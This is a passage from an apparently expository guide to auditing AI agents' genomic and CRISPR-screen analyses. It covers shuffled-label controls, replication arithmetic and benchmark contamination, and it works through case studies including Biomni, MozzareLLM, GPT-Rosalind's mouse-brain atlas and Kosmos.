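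At a 5% false discovery rate, no more than about one shuffle in 20 should produce any hits. When no gene has a real effect, every hit is false, so the false discovery rate is the chance of getting any hits. If three of ten shuffles produce hits, something is probably wrong with the statistics. Counting cells as if they were donors would cause this.

The agent has to repeat the whole analysis on the shuffled data, including any choice among results, because choosing the best of several analyses raises the chance of a false positive. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) illustrates this with a 2% chance that one analysis looks convincing when there is nothing to find. If someone tries 20 independent analyses and shows the best one, the chance rises to 33% (1 − 0.98^20). If real effects look convincing 90% of the time, a convincing result from a single analysis is 45 times as likely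 when the effect is real as when it isn't. For the best of 20, it is only 2.7 times as likely. Rerunning only the final script on shuffled labels would give the 2% rate, because it leaves out the choice among 20 analyses. The agent should therefore start again from the original prompt, with the same freedom as before and without being told that the labels are shuffled.

Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, 2026) tested a coding agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 public datasets, none of them genomic. Each dataset came with a yes-or-no question, which the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent ran 100 analyses of each real dataset and 100 of a version with every column shuffled.

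For five datasets, the answers averaged above 50 and were clearly different from those on shuffled data. For five others, they averaged below 50. For the last dataset, on class sizes and school results, the answers averaged 55.8 but overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to count as evidence. A single run could have produced a "yes" for any of the 11. The agent also sometimes gave a strong yes on shuffled data, either because it misunderstood statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value.

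Two hundred runs per question would be expensive for a long genomic analysis, but most verdicts settled within five runs on the real data. The three closest cases needed many more.

When shuffling genomic data, the laboratory should move only the sample labels and keep each sample's measurements intact, because measurements of different genes are correlated. All cells from a donor must get the same label. With three patients and three healthy donors, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so shuffling can't show that a result is rarer than one in 20.

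Shuffling the labels also can't detect a confounded design, such as one with all the patients in one batch and all the healthy donors in another, because a pure batch effect would disappear just as a real disease effect would. Shuffling only within batches reveals the problem, because every sample in a batch has the same label and the shuffle changes nothing.

### The *Candidozyma auris* reanalysis

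Published results can also serve as a known answer, although a weaker one. *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* (Nekrutenko, Callan and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed two published studies of *Candidozyma auris*, a fungus that causes drug-resistant infections in hospitals. The agent, Claude Code, used the papers from those studies to match each sequencing file to its strain and condition. People reviewed its plan before it continued, and the Galaxy platform ran the standard steps.

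The team then compared its fold changes with the published ones. A fold change is the ratio of a gene's activity in one group to its activity in the other. R² measures how closely the two sets of values follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Comparison | Genes compared | R² | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, mutant and original strain | 203 | 0.94 | 99% |
| First study, two natural strains | 165 | 0.89 | 97% |
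| Second study, the two strains in laboratory culture | 76 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Second study, the two strains in mice | 259 | 0.9998 | 100% |

The published studies used an older list of gene identifiers, so someone had to match the old names to the new ones. The agent proposed pairing the genes whose fold changes were most similar, which would have spoiled the comparison. This pairing gave an R² of 0.9996, higher than three of the four correct R² values. When the team checked the pairs against the official record of old and new identifiers, only two of 203 were right.

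The high R² was inevitable because the agent had paired the genes on the same values it then compared. Shuffling the published fold changes among the genes would also have exposed this, because the agent's method would have found equally similar partners and produced much the same R². Pairing the genes by their official identifiers, which the agent had also suggested, solved the problem, and the paired genes encoded identical proteins.

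The correct figures show that the agent and its supervisors could reproduce two standard analyses, but not that the original findings are true. The reanalysis used the same sequencing reads, so any accident in the original cultures would appear in both versions. The comparison also covered only genes that the papers had reported as changed, so in effect it tested recall but not precision, and extra false hits in the reanalysis would not have lowered the score. The agent also had the papers and their data tables. A laboratory that wants to test an agent's own judgement should withhold these until the agent has delivered its result.

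### Biomni's case studies

Biomni is a general biomedical agent from Stanford University. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe case studies in which scientists used it on their own questions. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) cites these as validation of the agent, which runs on Anthropic's model. The case studies are evidence of several different things.

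Biomni analysed gene activity in 336,162 cells from the developing human skeleton and recovered the known finding that a shared set of regulators controls RUNX2 and HHIP, two genes involved in bone formation. This is a useful positive control, since an analysis that missed the finding would be suspect. But the scientists who produced the dataset had already reported the finding from the same data. Biomni can also search the literature, and the case study doesn't show whether it found the result in the data or read about it.

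Biomni also reported unexpectedly high activity for three other regulators, AUTS2, ZFHX3 and PBX1. Recovering RUNX2 makes these somewhat more credible because it shows that the method can work on this dataset. It doesn't show how many of the method's other predictions are false, and the paper reports no experiment on the three genes. Anthropic says researchers had not connected the new regulators to human embryonic development, while Huang and colleagues call PBX1 a well-established regulator of the skeleton. To test AUTS2, a laboratory could disrupt it in developing bone cells and see whether the activity of its predicted target genes changes.

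Even without a truth set, a result can be checked against known physiological limits. Biomni analysed data from wearable sensors and reported that body temperature rose by an average of 2.19°C after meals, with a range from −0.11°C to 15.56°C. A rise of 15.56°C after a meal is physiologically impossible, so at least one value must come from a sensor fault or an analytical error, and such values may have inflated the average.

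In a third case, Biomni's design did pass a bench test. A scientist followed its protocol for inserting a piece of DNA into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into cells. Both colonies the scientist sequenced had exactly the intended sequence. This is good evidence that the protocol works, but it is not evidence that Biomni's data analyses are right.

### Three kinds of independent evidence

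A finding needs data that could have contradicted it. Ang and colleagues list several sources, including another group of patients, a different measuring technique and an experiment that disturbs the system. They protect against different errors:

| Evidence | Error it can expose | Error that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| The same analysis in another cohort | A chance difference or an unusual group of donors | A flaw in the shared method |
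| A different assay on the same samples, such as PCR instead of sequencing | A sequencing or software error | Unusual donors, or samples that someone handled differently |
| A bench experiment that disrupts the gene | A correlation without a causal effect | A difference between the cells in the dish and those in patients |

The fungus studies contain a small example of replication. The first study found that the gene SCF1 was about 150 times as active in one natural strain as in the other. The second study grew the same strains separately and found a difference of about 390-fold in culture and 22-fold in mice. The same strain had higher SCF1 activity in all three comparisons, though the size of the difference varied. Because both studies used the same two strains, they don't show whether SCF1 activity differs in the same way among other strains.

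Bench experiments are the slowest of the three. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Zitnik and colleagues note that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but that the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back is still often anecdotal. To estimate how often such findings are right, we also need to know how many failed or went untested.

### How much a replication adds

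Suppose an agent tests 10,000 candidate genes, of which 2% have a real effect. The test has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. The laboratory then repeats the test on all the hits, with the same power and false-positive rate:

| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Hits in the first test | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| Hits that pass an independent replication | 128 | about 25 | 84% |
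| Hits that pass if the replication repeats half of the false positives | 128 | 245 | 34% |

As in the earlier example with 20,000 genes, most of the first hits are false. An independent replication removes 95% of the false hits and keeps 80% of the true ones. If the second test repeats half of the first test's false positives, most of this benefit is lost, even though the laboratory can still report that 373 genes replicated.

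A positive result from an independent test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that a hit is true by 16 (80% / 5%). If the replication instead repeats half of the false positives, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.6 (80% / 50%). Repeating that replication may add nothing, because a false hit that passed due to a shared error will probably pass again for the same reason.

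If a corrected list's false discovery rate really is 5%, about 95% of its hits are true before any replication, rather than 25%. This requires valid p-values, and shared errors such as batch effects make them invalid.

### What destroys independence

Two studies may share samples, because large genetic studies often pool the same volunteer cohorts and different disease studies may use the same healthy controls. An agent that finds two datasets under different names in a public archive may not notice that they overlap. Software can detect the overlap in genetic data by looking for nearly identical genomes. Two sets of samples can also share a batch if one laboratory processed them together.

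A shared pipeline can reproduce the same error in different people. Hansen and colleagues found that HG002 has an extra copy of a gene, DUSP22, on chromosome 16. The standard reference genome, GRCh38, has DUSP22 only on chromosome 6. An alignment program can therefore place reads from the extra copy on chromosome 6, where any differences between the copies look like variants. The same false variants could appear in everyone who has the extra copy, so the error could replicate in every cohort. Repeating the analysis with a more complete reference genome or a different technology would test the result better than adding more people.

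Even a new cohort is a weaker test if the agent learned the published answer in training. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) proposes hiding names from the model to test whether it relies on that knowledge. It notes that an earlier evaluation of GPT-4 on gene sets used blinded human judges but gave the model the real gene names. A laboratory can have the agent rank the genes once with coded names and once with real names, then compare the rankings. If famous genes rank lower with coded names, the agent was probably relying on their reputation. The laboratory can restore the names when the agent interprets the result, since knowledge of the literature is useful there.

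A recently released dataset helps only if its content is also new. *SoftGene* (2026) tested how well models describe what groups of genes do, using database releases from late 2025, after the training cutoff of one of the models. Many entries were much older than the releases, so the researchers concluded that using recent releases reduced contamination but did not eliminate it.

Developers can also spoil a public truth set by tuning their tools on it. The *Dysgu* team trained its variant caller on calls from another Genome in a Bottle sample, HG001, so it did not measure precision on that sample. Corpas and colleagues, however, expect competition to push developers to tune agents on well-known reference datasets. They recommend that the organisations running these datasets keep some data secret until a system is submitted for testing, and change the test data periodically. Data from outside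 clinical sites also stop being an independent test if developers have already used them for tuning.

Test sets are hard to keep secret. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how people copy new test sets into code repositories, forums and other datasets, and how those copies can end up in training data.

### Choosing an audit dataset

An audit dataset is one that a laboratory uses to decide whether to trust an agent with its own work. A reasonable way to choose one is as follows:

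1. Match the planned work. The organism, technology, tissue, ancestry, file sizes and type of question should be as close as possible to those of the real study.
2. Find out how the answer became known. It should come from a different method than the one under test, such as a planted signal, a laboratory measurement or a second sequencing technology.
3. Look for earlier exposure. Read the developers' documentation to see which datasets they used for training or tuning. If an agent's tools were tuned on Genome in a Bottle, a laboratory could use the samples in *Quartet DNA reference materials and datasets for comprehensively evaluating germline variant calling*, which have about 4.1 million known small variants each and cover 87.8% of the reference genome.
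4. Test the model's memory. Without giving it the file, ask it to complete rows of the table or to say which rows are real, as *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) does. Compare its answers with those of a simple statistical method, because some values are easy to guess. A model that fails this test may still know the main conclusion.
5. Include enough known effects, and some samples with nothing to find. An agent that finds all of ten known variants could still have a true recall as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. It would have to find all of about 60 to show that its recall is above 95%.
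6. Write down the pass mark, run the agent, and have someone examine every disagreement or a random sample of them. Keep part of the data locked for the next version of the agent.

A laboratory's own unpublished data are often the best choice because no model has trained on them. Another option is a little-studied topic. The Lundberg Lab at Stanford chose primary cilia, antenna-like structures on cells, to compare Claude with human experts at choosing genes for a screen. Anthropic reports that the lab avoided well-studied topics because Claude might already have learned their results. The lab planned to screen the whole genome afterwards to establish the right answer.

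### Reading a failed replication

A failed replication may mean that the finding was false, that the second study was too small, or that the two studies measured different things. Someone should check the positive controls first, because if the new dataset doesn't show accepted effects, its failure to show the reported finding means little. They should also confirm that both analyses used the same gene identifiers and the same direction of comparison, since the fungus reanalysis shows how easily identifiers can go wrong.

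A failed replication should count for more when the replication had high power. In the example with 10,000 genes, a hit had a 25% chance of being true after the first test. If it then fails a replication with 80% power, the chance falls to about 6%. If the replication had only 30% power, the chance falls to about 19%, so the failure hardly matters. Replications often have less power than planned. A gene is more likely to become a hit when chance has exaggerated its effect, so first estimates tend to be too large, and a replication designed to detect the exaggerated effect will be too small to detect the real one reliably.

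As with the two vitamin D analyses, the confidence intervals are more informative than the verdicts. Suppose the first study found that a gene's activity doubles in patients. If the second study's interval runs from a 30% decrease to a 110% increase, no change and a doubling both remain possible. If it runs from a 10% decrease to a 30% increase, the study has ruled out a doubling but not a small effect.

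A whole list of hits can have a low replication rate even when the second study was done correctly. In the example, only about 23% of the first test's 650 hits would pass an independent replication, even if both tests worked exactly as designed. The laboratory can calculate this expected rate before it opens the new data, then compare the observed rate with it.

The populations or tissues may also differ in ways that affect the result. In a genome-wide association study, for example, a variant may mark a nearby causal variant in people of one ancestry but not in people of another. An agent can produce plausible explanations of this kind for almost any failure. If it revises the claim or the analysis to fit the new data, the laboratory needs a third dataset to test the revised version.

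## Checking agent analyses of CRISPR screens

A CRISPR screen is easier to check than most genomic data because the laboratory can build controls into the experiment. An agent that starts from a finished table of results may not have the control data, so the reviewer has to know which controls to ask for. The reviewer has to check both the list of hits and the explanation of why those genes matter, which laboratories have begun to have language models write. The controls can reveal many errors in the list but do little to test the explanation.

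### From guides to hits

In a pooled screen, a virus carries thousands of guides into one population of cells. Each guide is a short RNA that leads the protein Cas9 to cut a matching stretch of DNA, and the cell's imperfect repair often disables the gene there. After a few weeks, the laboratory sequences the guides in the remaining cells and compares their counts with those at the start. If a guide falls from 400 reads per million to 100, cells carrying it are a quarter as common as before, which suggests that cells need the gene to grow or survive. Most screens use several guides per gene. A program such as MAGeCK ranks all the guides by how far they fell, and puts a gene high on the list of hits if its guides consistently rank near the top.

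An imaging-based screen photographs cells instead of counting survivors. *Brieflow* (Di Bernardo, Kern and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a screen of 5,072 genes in HeLa cells, a common human laboratory line. The software outlined about 72 million cells, took 1,651 measurements of each, and used sequencing inside the cells to identify which guide each one carried. It matched only 44% of the outlined cells to a single disrupted gene. From the matched cells, it calculated an average profile for each gene and clustered genes with similar profiles. Genes that do similar jobs tend to cluster together because losing them damages the cell in similar ways. Genes can also be ranked by how far their profiles are from those of control cells.

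A Perturb-seq screen reads the RNA in each cell along with its guide. Analysts compare cells carrying guides for one gene with control cells and list the genes whose activity has changed. Shi, Korshunova and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* to make the mouse-brain atlas that OpenAI's agents later analysed. They injected 74 young mice with guides for 1,947 genes and collected the brains three to four weeks later. For each type of neuron, they measured which guides had become rarer and which genes' activity had changed.

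### False signals and their controls

| False signal | How it misleads | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Weak guides | A gene that matters looks unimportant | Measure how often the guides edit their targets |
| Off-target cuts | A guide damages a second gene, and the intended gene appears responsible | Agreement between guides; a repeat with new guides |
| Harm from the cutting itself | Cells suffer even if they don't need the gene | Guides that cut harmless sites; the positions of the hits on the chromosomes |
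| Few cells per gene | Chance differences look like an effect | Cell counts; correlation between replicates |
| Batch effects | Cells differ because of the plate or the day | Control guides in every batch |

Weak guides mostly hide real effects. When Shi and colleagues tested guides for 15 of their genes in cultured cells, the guides edited their targets 46.5% of the time on average. In the brain, the RNA of well-expressed target genes fell by only 18.1% per guide. The drop in RNA probably understates the damage to the genes, since a broken gene can still produce RNA. Even so, if targeting a gene changed nothing, an agent shouldn't report that the gene has no role.

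Agreement between guides is the best protection against off-target cuts. Suppose each guide has a 5% chance of giving a false signal, independently of the others. With four guides per gene, at least one guide would give a false signal for 18.5% of genes, or about 360 of the 1,947. At least two would do so for 1.4%, or about 27 genes. Shi and colleagues therefore required two of a gene's four guides to show a loss of cells before they called the gene a hit.

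All the guides for a gene can give the same misleading result when the cutting itself harms the cells. Cancer cells often carry many extra copies of a stretch of DNA, and a guide for any gene in that stretch makes Cas9 cut every copy. So many cuts can kill a cell even if it doesn't need the gene. To find this error, the reviewer should check whether the hits sit next to one another on a chromosome in a region with extra copies. If the hits include genes that the cells don't switch on, the cutting is the likely cause. Software can correct for this effect, and the agent's log should record whether the agent used it.

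Two kinds of control guide separate the effect of cutting DNA from other effects. A non-targeting guide matches nothing in the genome, so cells that carry it provide the baseline. A safe-targeting guide cuts at a site where the damage should be harmless. Shi and colleagues included 400 of each. They randomly sorted the safe-targeting guides into 100 groups of four and analysed each group as if it were a gene, so any apparent effect of these pseudo-genes is false.

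This check matters because the atlas involves more than 32,330 comparisons, each for a combination of disrupted gene and cell type with over 50 nuclei. The researchers corrected for the number of genes tested within a comparison, but, as with shuffled labels, up to one in 20 comparisons with no real effect can still produce a false hit. That would mean about 1,600 if none of the 32,330 had a real effect. If many more than five of the 100 pseudo-genes produce hits in a given cell type, either the statistics are too lenient or cutting alone changes the cells.

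Even a very large screen can have few cells per comparison. The atlas has 7.7 million nuclei but a median of only 1,795 per disrupted gene. Across 31 groups of cell types, that's about 58 each, and the minimum for analysis was 20. Shi and colleagues warn that subtle effects are hard to detect at this depth. Their test also treats nuclei from the same mouse as independent observations. This is less of a problem here than in a comparison of patients with healthy donors because, as the Luo Lab explains, each brain in this kind of screen is a mosaic of different disruptions. A mouse with unusual biology therefore affects both the edited cells and the controls.

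Analysts can also use the control guides to remove batch effects. Di Bernardo and colleagues used cells with non-targeting guides to estimate the differences between plates and wells, then subtracted them. A test for batch differences gave a p-value of about 0.001 before the correction and 0.52 afterwards. This correction is impossible for a batch with no control cells, so an agent should stop or exclude that batch.

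A high correlation between replicates across all genes can be misleading. Almost every cell line dies without the same basic genes, so even two different lines will give fairly similar results. Replicates of one line should agree with each other better than with other lines, especially on the genes that only some lines need.

In a viability screen, researchers can measure the accuracy of an agent's hit list by comparing it with published lists of essential and non-essential genes. Nearly all dividing cells need the essential genes, such as those for the ribosomes that build proteins, and most don't need the non-essential ones, such as those for smell receptors. Suppose the agent's hits include 630 of 700 essential genes and nine of 900 non-essential ones. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 1%. At that rate, another 15,000 genes that the cells don't need would add about 150 false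 hits. The lists have to suit the cells being screened. Neurons no longer divide, so they can survive without some genes that a cancer cell line needs.

### Comparison with an independent screen

The model for checking one screen against another is Dempster, Pacini and colleagues' 2019 comparison of cancer screens from the Broad Institute in the United States and the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain. Both institutes had disrupted most human genes in hundreds of cancer cell lines, and 147 lines were in both collections. They used different guides, and Sanger let the cells grow for 14 days while Broad let them grow for 21.

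The results agreed closely despite these differences. Both datasets identified the genes that nearly all the cell lines need, as any working screen should. More impressively, they also agreed on many genes that only particular lines need. Genetic features that predicted a line's dependence on a gene in one dataset often did so in the other.

To find the causes of the remaining disagreements, the researchers at each institute ran further screens. Most of the systematic differences came from the guide libraries and the length of the experiment. A gene whose loss kills cells slowly may be a hit at 21 days but not at 14. If an agent's hit fails in a second screen, the person checking it should therefore compare the guides and durations of the two screens before calling the hit false.

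Both institutes used Cas9 to cut DNA in the same cell lines, so damage from cutting could produce the same false hit in both screens. Such a shared error removes much of the value of a second positive result, as in the earlier arithmetic on replication. For a hit in a region with extra copies, a screen that switches genes off without cutting them would be a better test. Because the Broad and Sanger data are public, the laboratory should finalize the agent's hit list before letting the agent search those data.

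For the mouse-brain atlas, Shi and colleagues compared their results for each of five genes with published data from mice bred without that gene. The correlations between the changes in gene activity ranged from 0.48 to 0.85. For one gene, *Mef2c*, they also compared their neurons with human brain immune cells that were grown from stem cells and lacked the gene, and the correlation was only 0.05. An agent that cited the immune-cell study as support, or as a failed replication, would have misread it, because the effect of losing *Mef2c* depends on the cell type.

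### From a hit to an explanation

A reliable hit shows that disrupting a gene changes the cells, but not why. Standard tools for explaining the change can mislead. One common method checks whether the genes that changed include more disease genes than chance would predict. Shi and colleagues found that many of their disruptions seemed to affect genes linked to disorders of brain development. They then drew 1,000 comparison sets of other genes with similar activity in the brain, and in many cases these sets overlapped with the changed genes at least as much as the disease genes did. Very active genes are easier to measure, so they appear more often among the changed genes whether or not they are related to the disease. An agent that ran only the standard test would have reported many false links to brain disorders.

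Language models bring a further risk of circular reasoning. Any clustering of genes depends on a setting that controls the number of clusters, and *HypoGeneAgent* (2025) uses agents to choose it. The agents propose functions for each cluster, and the method picks the setting at which these descriptions agree within clusters and differ between them. This is a reasonable way to find familiar biology, but it favors clusters that are easy to explain, so a good explanation is no longer independent evidence that a cluster is real.

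Measures of an agent's performance can also leave out whether its conclusions are correct. In *PerturbAgent*, Pei, Qu and colleagues report that their system for single-cell screens reliably completes its tasks and supports its summaries with citations, but an agent can do both and still give the wrong mechanism.

### MozzareLLM's confidence levels

Iain Cheeseman's laboratory at the Whitehead Institute and MIT runs imaging screens that can produce hundreds of clusters. Cheeseman used to interpret them all himself. Anthropic reports that he can recall the functions of about 5,000 genes but still needed hundreds of hours to analyse the data. Di Bernardo, a doctoral student in the lab, built MozzareLLM to automate his approach.

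MozzareLLM gives a language model the genes in a cluster, with descriptions of their functions from the protein database UniProt. The model names the cluster's main biological process, then labels each gene as an established part of that process, a gene with another known function that may have a new role in it, or a gene about which little is known. It also rates its confidence in the named process as high, medium or low, according to the share of genes it labelled as established.

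The rating therefore measures how well a cluster matches known biology, not the probability that a new gene belongs there. In the HeLa screen, 73 of 227 clusters from cells that were not dividing got a high rating. On average, each of the 73 contained 16.6 established genes, 7.4 with a possible new role and 1.7 that were poorly understood. The established genes determine the rating, but a laboratory would spend its money on the other nine or so, about 660 candidates across the 73 clusters. Conversely, a correct cluster of genes that share an unknown function would get a low rating because few of them would be established.

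The main evidence for the ratings is a negative control in which Di Bernardo and colleagues shuffled the genes among the clusters and ran MozzareLLM again. Only one of 256 shuffled clusters (0.4%) got a high rating, compared with 32.2% of the real ones. That cluster had six genes, which by chance included related genes with similar descriptions. So the model rarely reports a clear process in a random group of genes. But the control tests whole clusters, and the more likely error is a stray gene in a good cluster. A cluster of twenty ribosome genes and one unrelated gene would still get a high rating, and the model might invent a new role for the unrelated gene.

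Nobody seems to have measured whether the ratings are calibrated, that is, whether candidates from high-rated clusters pass laboratory tests more often than those from low-rated ones, and by how much. The *Brieflow* results contain no such test. Anthropic, which sells the model, says that Cheeseman, a satisfied customer, considers the confidence levels crucial for deciding what to follow up. It also quotes him as saying that Claude finds things he missed and that his laboratory can verify them. It doesn't report how many suggestions the laboratory has tested or how many failed.

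A partial shuffle would be an easy first test. It would replace two genes in each real cluster with random ones and count how often MozzareLLM gives the random genes a plausible new role. Checking whether its confidence levels are calibrated requires experiments. The laboratory could test, say, 30 candidates from each level without telling the experimenters which level each candidate came from.

### The Lundberg laboratory's test

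The Lundberg Lab's experiment on primary cilia has a better design for measuring accuracy, because a whole-genome screen will provide the answers. Anthropic says a focused screen can cost more than $20,000, so laboratories usually test only a few hundred genes. Students and postdocs propose these genes in a spreadsheet, justifying each with a sentence or a link. Claude instead finds candidates using a map of the cell's molecules that includes which proteins bind to each other and which molecules have similar structures.

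Anthropic gives a hypothetical result in which Claude finds 150 of 200 true genes and the human experts find 80. Claude's result would be impressive only if both lists were of similar length, because a longer list will include more true genes by chance. A random list of 300 out of 20,000 genes would contain about three of the 200, while a random list of 15,000 would contain about 150. The laboratory should fix the length of the lists in advance.

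Claude also has a map that the experts don't use, so if its list beats theirs, the map could be the reason. To help separate the map's effect from Claude's, a simple program without a language model could make a third list, ranking genes by how closely the map connects them to known cilia genes. The whole-genome screen will also have errors, for example from weak guides, so a gene that both Claude and the experts chose but the screen missed is worth testing again.

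Anthropic suggests that even a tie would favour Claude because it is faster. Its speed saves staff time, but the screen that follows costs the same whoever chose the genes. Anthropic's account dates from January 2026, before the whole-genome screen was run, so it doesn't include the screen's results.

### 1,946 agents and the mouse-brain atlas

The study by OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research used agents almost entirely to interpret results. The experiments were already complete when 1,946 agents, running OpenAI's life-science model GPT-Rosalind, began work on the atlas. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, some agents analysed how the cells responded while others searched the literature. The system combined their work into a map linking genes, cell responses, earlier studies and possible mechanisms.

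The researchers estimate that one person would need months to a year to do the work the agents did in 32 minutes. They assumed a reading time for each disruption and paper and did not time anyone, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026). For the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources, compared with 11 for a single agent.

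Experts compared 20 matched pairs of reports, each with one report from the many-agent system and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. They considered novelty, supporting evidence, priority for follow-up and confidence. Of 60 judgments, 45 favoured the many-agent report, 10 favoured the single agent's, and five were ties.

The preference is probably real. The 60 judgments cover only 20 pairs of reports, so they aren't all independent. Even if we count only 20 independent comparisons, the 75% has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, which still leaves it above half.

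But an expert's preference doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since the expert may be choosing the better of two wrong ones. Both systems worked from the same atlas, so a false signal in the data could lead both to wrong explanations. A blinded expert can still see that one report is longer or has more references, and may find it more convincing for that reason. A new explanation may also be less likely to be correct, since it usually has less earlier evidence behind it. Both news reports say explicitly that the 75% does not establish that the explanations are correct.

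The atlas already contains the data needed to test the agents' accuracy. Someone could give the agents the results for the safe-targeting pseudo-genes, labelled with the names of real disease genes. These data contain no biology to explain, so a good system should report that it found nothing. The experts could then review these reports mixed in with real ones. Another test would swap the results of two genes. If the report on each gene stays much the same after the swap, the agents are summarising the literature on that gene and barely using the experiment.

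Commercial interests give outsiders another reason to run such tests. The atlas's authors include PerturbAI staff. Its last author, Xin Jin, is a professor at Scripps and a co-founder of PerturbAI, as OpenAI said when introducing her at a talk. The companies plan to look for drug targets together.

### The DCTN1 and cholesterol lead

The most widely reported lead concerns *DCTN1*, a gene for part of the machinery that carries cargo inside the cell. Mutations in it cause Perry syndrome, a rare inherited disease that resembles Parkinson's. EconoTimes reports that when the screen disrupted the mouse version, *Dctn1*, genes for making cholesterol became more active, and that GPT-Rosalind proposed cholesterol transport as a possible mechanism.

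The idea is plausible because cells take in cholesterol through compartments called lysosomes, and they make more of their own when too little reaches the membranes where they sense it. If cholesterol gets stuck in the lysosomes, a cell can have plenty of it and still increase production. But a general stress response or a change in growth signals could also make these genes more active.

Some checks need only the existing data. The researchers required two of four guides to agree when they measured the loss of cells. For gene activity, they pooled the cells carrying any of a gene's four guides, so a single guide with an off-target cut might account for the whole *Dctn1* result. Analysing the four guides separately would test this. Another check is to count how many other disruptions affect the same cholesterol genes. Shi and colleagues found changes in cholesterol synthesis after disrupting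 *Tsc1* and *Tsc2*, which control a major growth pathway. If dozens of unrelated genes have the same effect, it is weak evidence of anything specific to *Dctn1*.

If the signal survives, each part of the explanation needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing *Dctn1* activates the cholesterol genes | Disrupt it in new neurons with new guides, then add a working copy that the guides can't cut | Activity rises, then returns to normal | No rise, or activity stays high after the working copy restores the protein |
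| The cause is blocked transport | Stain the neurons for cholesterol. Supply it in particles that must pass through lysosomes, then in a form that bypasses them | Cholesterol collects in lysosomes, and only the bypassing form lowers the genes' activity | Cholesterol looks normal, and both forms work as they do in healthy neurons |
| Blocked transport contributes to Perry syndrome | Compare neurons grown from patients' cells with the same neurons after correcting the mutation, then clear the lysosomes of cholesterol with a drug | Patients' neurons have the blockage, and clearing it helps them survive | No blockage, or the neurons die just as fast without it |

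The second experiment is the most informative about the proposed mechanism. A stress response could also activate the cholesterol genes, but it would not by itself explain why cholesterol works only when it bypasses the lysosomes.

The third claim is the furthest from the data. The screen tries to disable *Dctn1* completely, whereas people with Perry syndrome have one normal copy and one that makes an altered protein. The mice were also about six weeks old when the researchers collected their brains, and the disease usually begins in middle age. Even if the first two experiments succeed, cholesterol transport could have no part in the disease.

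## What human reviewers can check, and how many results

A laboratory can't run experiments like those for *Dctn1* on every lead that agents produce, so people have to choose which leads to test this way. Few people know enough to judge a whole analysis alone. A statistician may not know how a healthy neuron handles cholesterol, and a neurobiologist may not notice that a test treated each nucleus, rather than each mouse, as an independent sample. Reviewers also miss errors, disagree with one another, and read far more slowly than agents write.

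### Who can catch which errors

| Reviewer | Needs to see | Can catch | Will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analyst | The plan, code, log and output files | Wrong sample groups, invalid tests, choices that change the result | A sound calculation with an implausible biological meaning |
| Biologist who knows the system | Effect sizes, controls and plots | Impossible values, mislabelled cell types, a familiar stress response presented as a new mechanism | Faulty code behind a plausible result |
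| Bench scientist | Laboratory records and the proposed experiment | Sample mix-ups, poor controls, a protocol that won't work | Selection among many analyses |
| Journal reviewer | The manuscript, a workflow that runs, and the log of tests | Conclusions stronger than the evidence, earlier work that contradicts them | Anything the researchers left out of the files |

The analyst has more to judge when agents choose their own methods. In *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure*, 30 agents running recent models each planned a reanalysis of the same published study of bacterial gene activity. They proposed 18 different workflows, and 29 of the 30 plans differed from the published workflow. Five of the eight decisions in each plan could change the result. A departure from the published method isn't necessarily a mistake, so the analyst must judge which choices are defensible and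 whether the conclusion depends on them.

The biologist is the most likely to notice an impossible value, such as the 15.56°C rise in body temperature that Biomni reported. The biologist should write down the results they expect for the controls and the best-known genes before reading the agent's explanation, because a plausible explanation can make almost any list of genes look sensible.

Sometimes only the bench scientist knows that a colleague processed the patient samples on a different day, or that one batch of cells grew badly. Bench scientists also carry out the follow-up experiments, but they can test very few leads. Ying, Tyshkovskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous AI Agents Discover Aging Interventions from Millions of Molecular Profiles*, had agents search public data for treatments that make tissue look biologically younger, and the agents found more than 500. The team gave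 one of them, the heart drug ouabain, to old mice for three months, and they became less frail than untreated mice. This is good evidence for ouabain, which earlier work had already linked to better physical function in old mice, but it provides little evidence about the other candidates.

Journal reviewers usually see the least of an analysis. Corpas and colleagues suggest that researchers deposit a workflow that reviewers can rerun with different settings or fresh data. A reviewer could then test whether the conclusion depends on a single threshold. The reviewer also needs the agent's log, because rerunning the workflow wouldn't show how many other versions the agent had tried.

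### Audits of agents' statements

Edison Scientific's Kosmos takes a dataset and a broad research objective and works on them for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. To measure its accuracy, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (*Kosmos*, 2025) took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked independent scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to redo the analysis their own way or search the literature themselves.

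The paper gives percentages, and these are the counts that fit them:

| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretations combine results from the data with results from the literature, so they can inherit errors from both. If an interpretation needed one correct analysis and one correct literature statement, it would be right about 70% of the time even if Kosmos always combined them properly. With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy could be from about 36% to 77%. Still, a reviewer with little time should start with the interpretations.

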